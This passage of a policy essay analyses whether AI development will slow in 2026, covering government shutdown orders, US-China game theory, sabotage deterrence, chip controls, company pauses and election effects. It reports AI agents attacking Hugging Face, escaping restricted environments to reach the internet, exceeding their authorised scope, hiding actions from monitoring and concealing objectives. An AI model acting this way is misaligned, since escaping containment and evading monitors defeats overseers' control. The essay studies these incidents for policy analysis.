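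Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous releases, based on outside assessments and with protection against political favouritism. The order gave the government that power without those safeguards. This could make restraint less durable. A company that thinks an order is arbitrary has more reason to fight the next one, and a later president who dislikes regulation can drop the order as quietly as it was imposed.

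A government can act both quickly and fairly, however. The shutdown power that California's experts proposed in November could also take effect at once, but officials would have to meet a stated standard of evidence. Most of the delay in civilian regulation comes from passing the law, so once such a power exists, officials could use it within hours.

The bigger weakness of the security measures is that neither stopped Anthropic or OpenAI from training a new model. The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may have slowed development slightly, because it kept foreign employees from using models that help with research. Rozenshtein warned that even a narrower control, on model weights alone, could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safety problems that worried the government. A government could slow a laboratory considerably by restricting foreign employees' access, but it would be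 choosing whom to stop by nationality, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the work is.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within days of the public launch of GPT-5.6. Officials had spent June deciding which customers could safely use a new model, but this attack did not depend on a customer having access. New York's law at least requires large developers to report on risks from the models they use internally. Security agencies could demand the same information, and they may be better at testing for hacking than any civilian regulator. But in June they were mainly worried about who else might get an American company's AI, and they will look inside the laboratories only if they regard the AI itself as a possible threat.

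## Whether the United States and China can hold back together

American officials have cited China as a reason both to restrict AI models and to leave AI companies alone. If China agreed to slow down too, the case for leaving the companies alone would weaken. Whether the two countries would keep such an agreement depends on what each could gain by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to analyze those incentives.

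### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If only one races, it wins and scores 10, while the other is at its mercy and scores −10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, but the expense and tension lower each side's score by 5, so each expects −5. The scores are made up, and the American score comes first in each cell.

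| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| US races | 10, −10 | −5, −5 |

Most versions of the race argument assume something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does. Suppose a country that races gets 10 instead of 0 if the other holds back, and −5 instead of −10 if the other races. Both then race and get −5, though each would have got 0 if both had held back.

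The table leaves out the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. Call that chance p, and suppose that losing control costs both countries 100. A country that races alone then expects

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p,

which falls below 0 once p exceeds about 9%. If p is 20%, the scores become:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 0, 0 | −28, −12 |
| US races | −12, −28 | −24, −24 |

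The United States now prefers to hold back if China does, and to race if China races. Holding back alone would not make catastrophe less likely, and the United States would also lose the contest. This is a stag hunt, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, and who each settle for a hare if they doubt the other will stay. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each country expects of the other.

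The United States and China can hold back together only if both governments fear losing control. If the United States puts p at 20% but China puts it at 2%, China expects a payoff of 7.8 from racing alone and will race. The United States will expect this and race too.

The table assumes that p is the same whether one country races or two. If a second racer instead makes both countries hurry, and so raises p from 20% to more than about 24%, the United States is better off holding back even while China races, and an agreement would be unnecessary if it believed this.

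### How much each side must be able to check

In the stag hunt, a country needs only enough evidence that its rival will hold back to do the same. With p at 20%, the United States should hold back if it sees more than a 25% chance that China is holding back. With p at 10%, that chance has to be above 82%. The two governments therefore need less proof from each other when both have a greater fear of losing control.

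Cooperation is much harder to sustain in a prisoner's dilemma. If an inspection finds China holding back, the United States learns only that it would gain by racing. An agreement can hold only if each side would catch cheating early enough to respond. Suppose that with probability d the other country notices in time to join the race. The cheater's expected payoff is then 10(1 − d) − 5d, which is negative only if d is above two-thirds.

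In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of game to allow for one country being ahead and for uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the countries are evenly matched, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible, then by their formulas the contest becomes a stag hunt once losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Doubling the uncertainty in the model lowers that figure to 0.8.

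A large lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the country behind less willing. If the leader would win nine equal contests out of ten, it will pause whenever the other country does. The country behind will match a pause only if losing control would be at least 3.7 times as bad as a safe win would be good, because racing while the leader pauses is its best chance to overtake. The Soviet response to the Baruch Plan fits this pattern.

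In the model, the approach of AGI could push governments either way. Racing looks better to them as they become surer that superintelligence is possible, and worse as they see more evidence that AI is hard to control. Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control is rising, and cite open letters, polls and Biden's executive order on AI. Trump has revoked that order, so their evidence is stronger for scientists and the public than for the US government, which would have to sign an agreement. They also treat each country as one person who decides once, whereas real governments would decide repeatedly, under pressure from companies and voters.

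### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who accepts the case for racing should want an agreement instead. That case assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They ask what else would follow if both assumptions were true, without defending either.

One consequence is a risk of war, because a country that expects its nuclear deterrent to become useless soon has a reason to attack its rival's data centres while it still can. The United States could avoid that risk if China hadn't noticed the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to hide the project, though the project's size would make that hard. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for the United States to use any of its lead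 for safety.

The assumptions also make losing control more likely. Superintelligence would be decisive only if it improved too fast for other countries to copy, which would leave its builders very little time to learn how to control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country's institutions, and could threaten the democracy that superintelligence was meant to defend.

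Katzke and Futerman accept that a government may still choose to race. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. But it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, and therefore goes ahead. The same reasoning favours restraint if an agreement can bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%, so the agreement doesn't have to make cheating impossible.

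Inspections can also reveal military secrets, which is a common reason arms control fails. Inspections work best when inspectors can easily tell a forbidden project from civilian activity and when the economy doesn't depend on the technology. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence meets both conditions, since it would need the largest data centres and nobody relies on it yet.

The claim that inspectors could tell the difference looks doubtful in 2026. The companies closest to superintelligence are training commercial models, and satellite images can show their buildings but not what the chips inside are computing. Inspectors would need access to the data centres or to records from the chips. Better algorithms could also make the project smaller. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect that people will eventually be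 able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, an agreement based on counting large data centres could delay superintelligence for years, but not for ever.

The argument also depends on leaders accepting its less welcome claim, that superintelligence could escape control or provoke an attack. A president may believe only that it would win wars, in which case he would still see the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

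### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base restraint on threats rather than trust. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. A country that seeks dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly spoiling a training run or, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres. The rivals have good reason to do so because they would otherwise face a dominant enemy if the project succeeded, or an AI that nobody controls if it failed.

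MAIM allows plenty of competition. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the United States to make more chips at home, adopt AI in its armed forces, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists. To keep deterrence stable, they recommend making clear in advance how each side would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and giving rivals some view of what happens inside them.

Sabotage could produce restraint even in the prisoner's dilemma, where leaders don't fear losing control. Suppose a sabotaged project gives its owner a payoff of −5 instead of 10. Racing alone is then no longer worthwhile if sabotage succeeds more than two-thirds of the time.

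Threatening to attack a rival's AI projects may not work that often. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out that if developers learn to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles remains, which would be dangerously unstable. In their 2026 paper with Matthew Rendall, they add that it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless, especially while leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. But all three think leaders might take that risk if a rival's AI were obviously improving itself at great speed. In that case the threat would become more credible near AGI, but the danger of war would also grow.

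It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that there is no tidy way to define the thresholds. If AI research speeds up a little every month, as it appears to have done in 2026, no single month's progress would seem to justify a war. They also claim that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, but little public evidence supports this. The countermeasures that Beijing threatened in November 2026 were a response to American limits on chips, though successful covert sabotage would be hard to see.

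### Whether China is racing

In a stag hunt, a false belief that the rival is racing can start a real race. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first, at least in public. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI competition, as saying that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Supporters of racing can point to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan, backed by more than $53 billion, to reach superintelligence. That plan shows what one company wants, and neither it nor China's public stance can rule out a secret state programme.

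China's AI rules are weak evidence that it would agree to halt training. They show that Beijing will accept some disadvantage to its companies, contrary to what Schmidt said in 2021. But the 2023 rules on generative AI restrict the release of services to the public. A laboratory can train a more powerful model without breaking them if it keeps the model to itself.

### What the two governments have agreed

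Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to talk about the risks of AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, called November the deadline for the dialogue's next exchange. Officials had already discussed AI during trade talks shortly before the summit, the state-owned China Daily reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

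In the second week of November, the two countries were still setting up the incident channel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The leaders therefore spoke on schedule, but it is unclear whether the dialogue's officials met separately. Xi called for coordination to address AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump opposed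 global rules that could constrain AI, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The most specific result concerned military use of AI. Bessent said the next day that both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That promise covers only military use, so either country could keep it while training models as fast as possible.

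All these agreements count as voluntary promises on the seven-step scale, and none slows development. They could still alter the game slightly. Shared testing methods might bring the two governments' estimates of p closer together. A quick warning that an AI had escaped could stop the other country from mistaking the AI's actions for a deliberate attack. But a channel for reporting accidents can't show that either side is holding back, and each government decides what to report.

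### How chip controls change the pressure to race

The United States has done more to slow China's AI development than to join China in slowing down, though its efforts to slow China have been inconsistent. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11, 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. None of those chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Rendall and colleagues take the looser controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced China either.

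Allegations against Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, then strengthened the case for tighter controls. The company, a large Nvidia customer, was accused of helping restricted chips reach China.

The rule that Commerce issued on November 16 requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from renting them there. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. It took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit, and the chip dispute remained unresolved afterwards, as The Straits Times noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

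Congress may go further. Members of both parties want to add chip limits to the annual defence bill, and the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both support the idea. The AI OVERWATCH Act, one proposal that Lau and colleagues describe, would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Trump has been less eager. He put off tougher limits, saying he didn't want to insult China just before he arrived for the summit. He also suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips in China in two or three years, once better ones exist.

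Chip controls can let the United States pause for longer before it loses its lead, because a rival with fewer chips catches up more slowly. But nothing in the export rules or the defence proposals requires the United States to use the extra time to pause.

The controls can also make China race harder. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes a feedback loop in which American talk of a winner-takes-all contest convinces Chinese leaders that they must catch up, and those efforts convince Americans that the contest is real. China answered earlier controls by limiting exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and by creating a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. Werner fears that if China felt permanently shut out, it might try to hold everyone else back by disrupting chip production in Taiwan.

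Which effect is stronger depends partly on how far behind China is, and published estimates go out of date quickly. In August 2024, Werner put the lag at about a year on public benchmarks. Abiri cited a shrinking gap in test scores rather than a lag in months, and Anthropic compared Fable 5 with Kimi K2.7 on only one narrow task. None of this shows how long the United States could safely pause at the end of 2026. If China has nearly caught up, the model by Roussel and colleagues implies that Beijing should be easier to persuade than in 2024 and Washington harder.

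Export controls would do more for joint restraint if Washington offered to relax them in return for inspections. Some of the methods used to enforce the controls would also help check a pause. Nvidia has announced that some foreign cloud companies will have to verify where its chips are, to prevent smuggling. Inspectors would need to know where chips are in both countries, including those that China makes itself.

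## Whether AI companies hold back as their stakes grow

AI companies voluntarily adopted most of the strongest brakes of 2026, while their valuations were higher than ever. Under the entrenchment argument, the opposite should happen. As a company earns more from AI and owes more for computing power, each month of delay costs it more, so it should restrain itself less and fight legal restraints harder.

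### The money at stake

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier.

Anthropic's profits are harder to judge. Press reports on its filings, collected in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), show a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Most of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can convert into shares rose in value along with the company. The operating loss for the first half of the year was $693 million, and by Anthropic's adjusted measure it made a profit of $1.6 billion. US rules don't require part-year figures like these to be audited.

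The figures for OpenAI are less certain. Axios reported in September, from unnamed sources, that its annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. That figure is recent income projected over a full year, so it isn't comparable with revenue already earned. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which build data centres, together planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their planned spending.

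A company's financial obligations may affect its restraint more than its earnings do. Anthropic must pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of the contracts, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft $252 billion of this "regardless of actual usage". Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, while The Register puts them at nearly a trillion.

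Spread evenly, $450 billion comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. If a third of the capacity were for training and stood idle for six weeks, Anthropic would waste about $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion, or less if it used the idle chips to serve customers. It could easily afford that, since it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the share sale. A pause of several years would be very hard to survive. Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year at the third quarter's pace, so the cloud contracts alone would take 66% to 95% of it unless sales of existing models kept growing.

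Shareholders have less power over Anthropic than over most listed companies. Its seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a separate trust appoints most of the board. Investors who dislike a pause therefore can't vote it down, but they can sell their shares, which would hurt employees who own stock and make it more expensive for the company to raise money. Trump also has a reason to oppose anything that would make AI shares fall, because he sees the industry as an engine of the American stock market, according to WPXI.

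### The promise Anthropic withdrew

The clearest case of a company loosening its own restraints came in February 2026. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling more dangerous models, to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 dropped that promise for cases where the company lacks a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, the company replaced its commitment to pause with safety "roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

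This fits the prediction that a company weakens its commitments as its models approach the thresholds that would trigger them. But Kaplan's reason was competition, which is different from the amount of money at stake. A company that resists a pause because it would lose income should also resist a law that pauses everyone, while a company that fears being overtaken by rivals should welcome one. Anthropic's later conduct mostly fits a fear of rivals. In June, when it had just raised money at a $965 billion valuation and confidentially filed a draft for its share sale, it wrote that the world would be better off if developers had a way to slow down or pause for a time, as Buntz (2026) reported in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*.

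Anthropic's prospectus fits the entrenchment argument better. In Mowshowitz's reading, it told investors that the company would not slow down alone, except to let in outside evaluators, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to build better AI. Those statements give shareholders a reason to object if Anthropic holds back.

### What stopped, and for how long

The companies nevertheless halted work at least five times between August and November. In each case the company itself made the decision.

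| Company and month | What stopped | How long | What came before | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) meant to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until August 28 | The attack on Hugging Face | Probably small, since GPT-6 Astra's release began on September 3 |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Break-ins by its own models | Unclear |
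| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days | A model got limited internet access | Lost ground to competitors, by OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date when the news broke | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Income from that model |
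| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | About six weeks, until at least January 2027 | No incident, according to Amodei | "Very substantial", in Amodei's view |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) give the details of the August halts. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Within a month Mowshowitz was waiting for version 6.2, so OpenAI seems to have abandoned that release but not the series.

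OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after its September pause but announced this only on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had fixed these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut agents down.

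So the pause led to some real safety work, but it also shows how much a voluntary halt depends on trust in the company. OpenAI decided what had to improve, judged that it had improved, and restarted three weeks before it told the public. METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies how to control AI, had separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

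The only income a company loses in a training halt is the extra its next model would bring in, which helps explain why OpenAI could bear an 11-day pause. If its revenue really is $70 billion a year and the next model would add a fifth to that, an 11-day delay costs about $420 million. Losing ground in the race, which OpenAI complained about, may hurt the company more, and this estimate leaves it out.

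Anthropic's November delay is the hardest case for the entrenchment argument to explain. The company paused in the month of its record share sale, though no accident had forced it to and rivals were close behind. Its February policy would probably not have required a pause in those conditions, and its prospectus had led investors to expect none. But the pause lasted only six weeks, and Anthropic had just raised about $79.4 billion from the sale. Amodei had also been calling for slower progress since September, so the investors who most disliked the risk of a pause could have chosen not to buy.

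### Amodei's proposal and its replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He said commercial incentives make the risks worse. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

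Amodei wrote that pacing AI development does not mean stopping training, and that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The obstacle is probably competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products. If so, companies that sincerely want to slow down together may be unable to do so without government support, and their failure to agree would be weak evidence that they were insincere.

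Altman agreed about pacing and promised to let evaluators in. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. That would limit release but leave development almost untouched. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had endorsed the whole plan and that xAI had recently raised $20 billion to speed up its work. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

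The employees had called for a slowdown first, in their July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Many signers presumably held shares, and Anthropic's listing later made thousands of its employees millionaires. They were therefore asking to slow progress that stood to make them a great deal of money. Like Amodei, though, they asked for a slowdown that would cover everyone, which protects shareholders better than a pause by one company would.

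### Fear, liability and advantage

Fear is the simplest explanation for all this, because someone who believed that AI might destroy humanity and that its safety may become harder to measure would want more time. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how safe they are.

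Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX's devotes 38. These warnings are weaker evidence of fear than they look, because shareholders find it harder to sue a company over a danger it disclosed. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic was not using talk of extinction to sell shares, since it toned that talk down in the document meant to sell them.

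Choices that hurt a company's business are better evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic had several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. The dispute with the Pentagon did hurt Anthropic, because Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company kept its position on surveillance and autonomous weapons throughout the dispute, so large stakes do not always make a company give way, though that position was never a brake on development.

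Restraint can also help a company recruit. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that some recruits name a practice only to fit in. A practice that attracts scarce engineers is partly an investment in hiring, so a company could keep it up without being afraid of anything.

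Fear of liability and regulation would also produce some of the same conduct. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and each of those organisations might seek damages. Anthropic warned that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, and that an accident at any frontier company could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" against all of them (*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Boston 25 News). That shared risk gives careful companies a selfish reason to want careless ones restrained.

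How much liability deters a company depends on the company's size. Suppose a company worth W can gain a share g of its value by going ahead with a risky model, and that with probability p the model causes harm H. The company can't pay more than it is worth, so fear of damages makes it hold back only if

p × min(H, W) > gW.

If g is 1% and the harm is $100 billion, a company worth $200 billion should hold back once p exceeds 2%. A company worth $1.75 trillion should hold back only once p exceeds 17.5%, because the same damages are smaller relative to its gain. For harms large enough to ruin either company, W cancels out and both should hold back once p exceeds 1%. Growth therefore weakens liability as a brake on moderate harms, which is consistent with the entrenchment argument, but not on catastrophes. Neither company has a financial reason to distinguish a harm that ruins it from one that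 kills millions.

Concern about liability explains OpenAI's September pause fairly well, and fear explains it equally well, since the pause followed an escape and ended when the company thought it had repaired the containment. Liability is a poor explanation for Anthropic's November delay, because nothing had happened that anyone could sue over. If Congress limited the damages companies can owe, that would help separate the two motives, because it should reduce pauses driven by liability but not those driven by fear.

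Critics suspect that Amodei wants a slowdown in order to bind competitors. Karpf, who has long analyzed the manifestos of technology executives, noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, had earned a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares. Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which described the plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei does want tighter limits on the chips China can buy.

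Support from Musk and Hassabis doesn't settle whether AI companies will hold back, because companies that are behind might favour a slowdown to catch up, and Alberto thinks only Anthropic and OpenAI now lead. The details of the rules a company backs would be better evidence. Export controls do Anthropic little harm and hurt its Chinese rivals. Audits for every developer burden small ones most, as Sacks objected. But a cap on using the best unreleased models for research would restrict Anthropic and OpenAI most, because they have the best models. A company that lobbied for such a cap and accepted it without exemptions would be hard to accuse of seeking advantage.

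Anthropic's restart will also be evidence of its motives. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and release and not to bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If the company's own evaluators still have serious doubts in January and it waits while OpenAI releases a better model, fear will be the best explanation. If it resumes on schedule despite those doubts, the promise will have restrained it about as little as the one it withdrew in February. The share price will also give outsiders a measure of what a pause costs, which they lacked in 2026. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, a 1% fall on news of a longer pause would mean that investors expect it to cost them $17.5 billion.

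## Whether job losses and local harms become votes

People who expect restraint on AI to grow often argue that AI will harm people, who will blame it, rank it high among political issues and elect politicians who then limit its development. American politics in 2026 provided some evidence on each step. Most voters had a low opinion of AI, and nearly every town that voted on data centres chose to restrict them. The argument is weakest at the last step, because those restrictions would barely slow a frontier developer. It is also weak at the start, because most of the anger was about data centres rather than lost jobs.

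### Who has lost work

Evidence of job losses was mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, updated a Stanford study of employment and found no broad displacement of workers. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That gap doesn't measure how many jobs AI destroyed, because it would appear if employment in exposed jobs fell by 19% while the peers' stayed level, or if employment in exposed jobs stayed level while the peers' grew by 23%.

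A shortage of entry-level jobs is a weak basis for a political movement. When a company stops hiring graduates, nobody is dismissed, and graduates who can't find work may blame the economy or the president as readily as AI. Young people also cast few votes. About one in ten voters in the November 2026 midterms was under 30, according to the AP Voter Poll (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). If every age within that group voted in equal numbers, people aged 22 to 25 would make up about 3% of voters, and many of them don't work in jobs exposed to AI. About half of voters under 30 said they were angry about the state of the country, but most said they were voting to oppose Trump. Job losses among people in their forties and fifties would affect elections far more.

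### Disliking AI and ranking it high

AI can look like a decisive issue or a minor one, depending on the poll question. In September, nearly three-quarters of voters polled by Quinnipiac University said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac asked about AI on its own, so voters could agree without giving up anything else they wanted.

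Polls that ask about many issues at once give a different result. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (October 8, 2026), registered voters rated how important 16 issues were to their vote. AI came eleventh, with 44% calling it very important, only two points behind abortion but well below the economy at 84%. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports on another October poll, by AP-NORC, in which about four in ten registered voters wanted Congress to give high priority to new AI laws, while eight in ten said the same of lowering living costs.

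Data centres provoked stronger feelings than AI's middling rank as an issue suggests. Pew Research Center found that 61% of voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres in the voters' area, and only 8% liked such leaders. A politician can therefore lose support by backing a local data centre, even among people who don't consider AI a major issue.

### What the 56% measured

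An exit poll seemed to show that AI had become a major election issue after all. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites it as finding that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure combines two answers, which Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports separately: 23% of voters called data centres crucial, and another 33% called them a major factor.

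They describe the question as one about data centres, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to "AI data centers". The 56% is therefore probably better evidence about views on data centres than about views on AI. The two are related, though. Most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and CBS News found that those voters opposed a data centre in their community, while people who expected AI to help society were more open to one.

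The figures appear to come from the same survey as the AP Voter Poll, which the polling firm SSRS conducted for seven news organisations. It covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, mostly between October 22 and November 3. Its sampling error was only 0.6 percentage points, but the form of the question affects the result. Voters rated each factor separately, so they could call all of them major. About nine in ten gave that rating to government corruption and to the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). When voters had to pick a single top issue, about four in ten chose the economy, three in ten the state of democracy, and one in ten each immigration and healthcare, leaving roughly one in ten for all other issues.

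### Whether data centres changed votes

In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 48% of those who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Opposition to data centres was still linked to voting plans after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But many Democrats were campaigning against data centres, so some voters may have adopted the opinion of a candidate they already liked. Most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area, CBS News found, and still voted mainly for Republicans.

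The Ohio Senate race is the most plausible case of data centres deciding a major contest. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by 50% to 45.1%. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so Husted would have drawn level if about 2.5% of voters had switched to him. If 23% of Ohio's voters considered data centres crucial, matching the national share, the issue would have decided the race by moving about one in nine of them from Husted to Brown. That could easily have happened, but Husted was also defending his seat when Trump's approval was only 38%. In Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, warned against reading too much into the results.

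Local politics offers clearer evidence. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, after the three had approved a data centre for Meta, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. In the same election, they voted two to one to ban data centres from the city.

### The ballot measures

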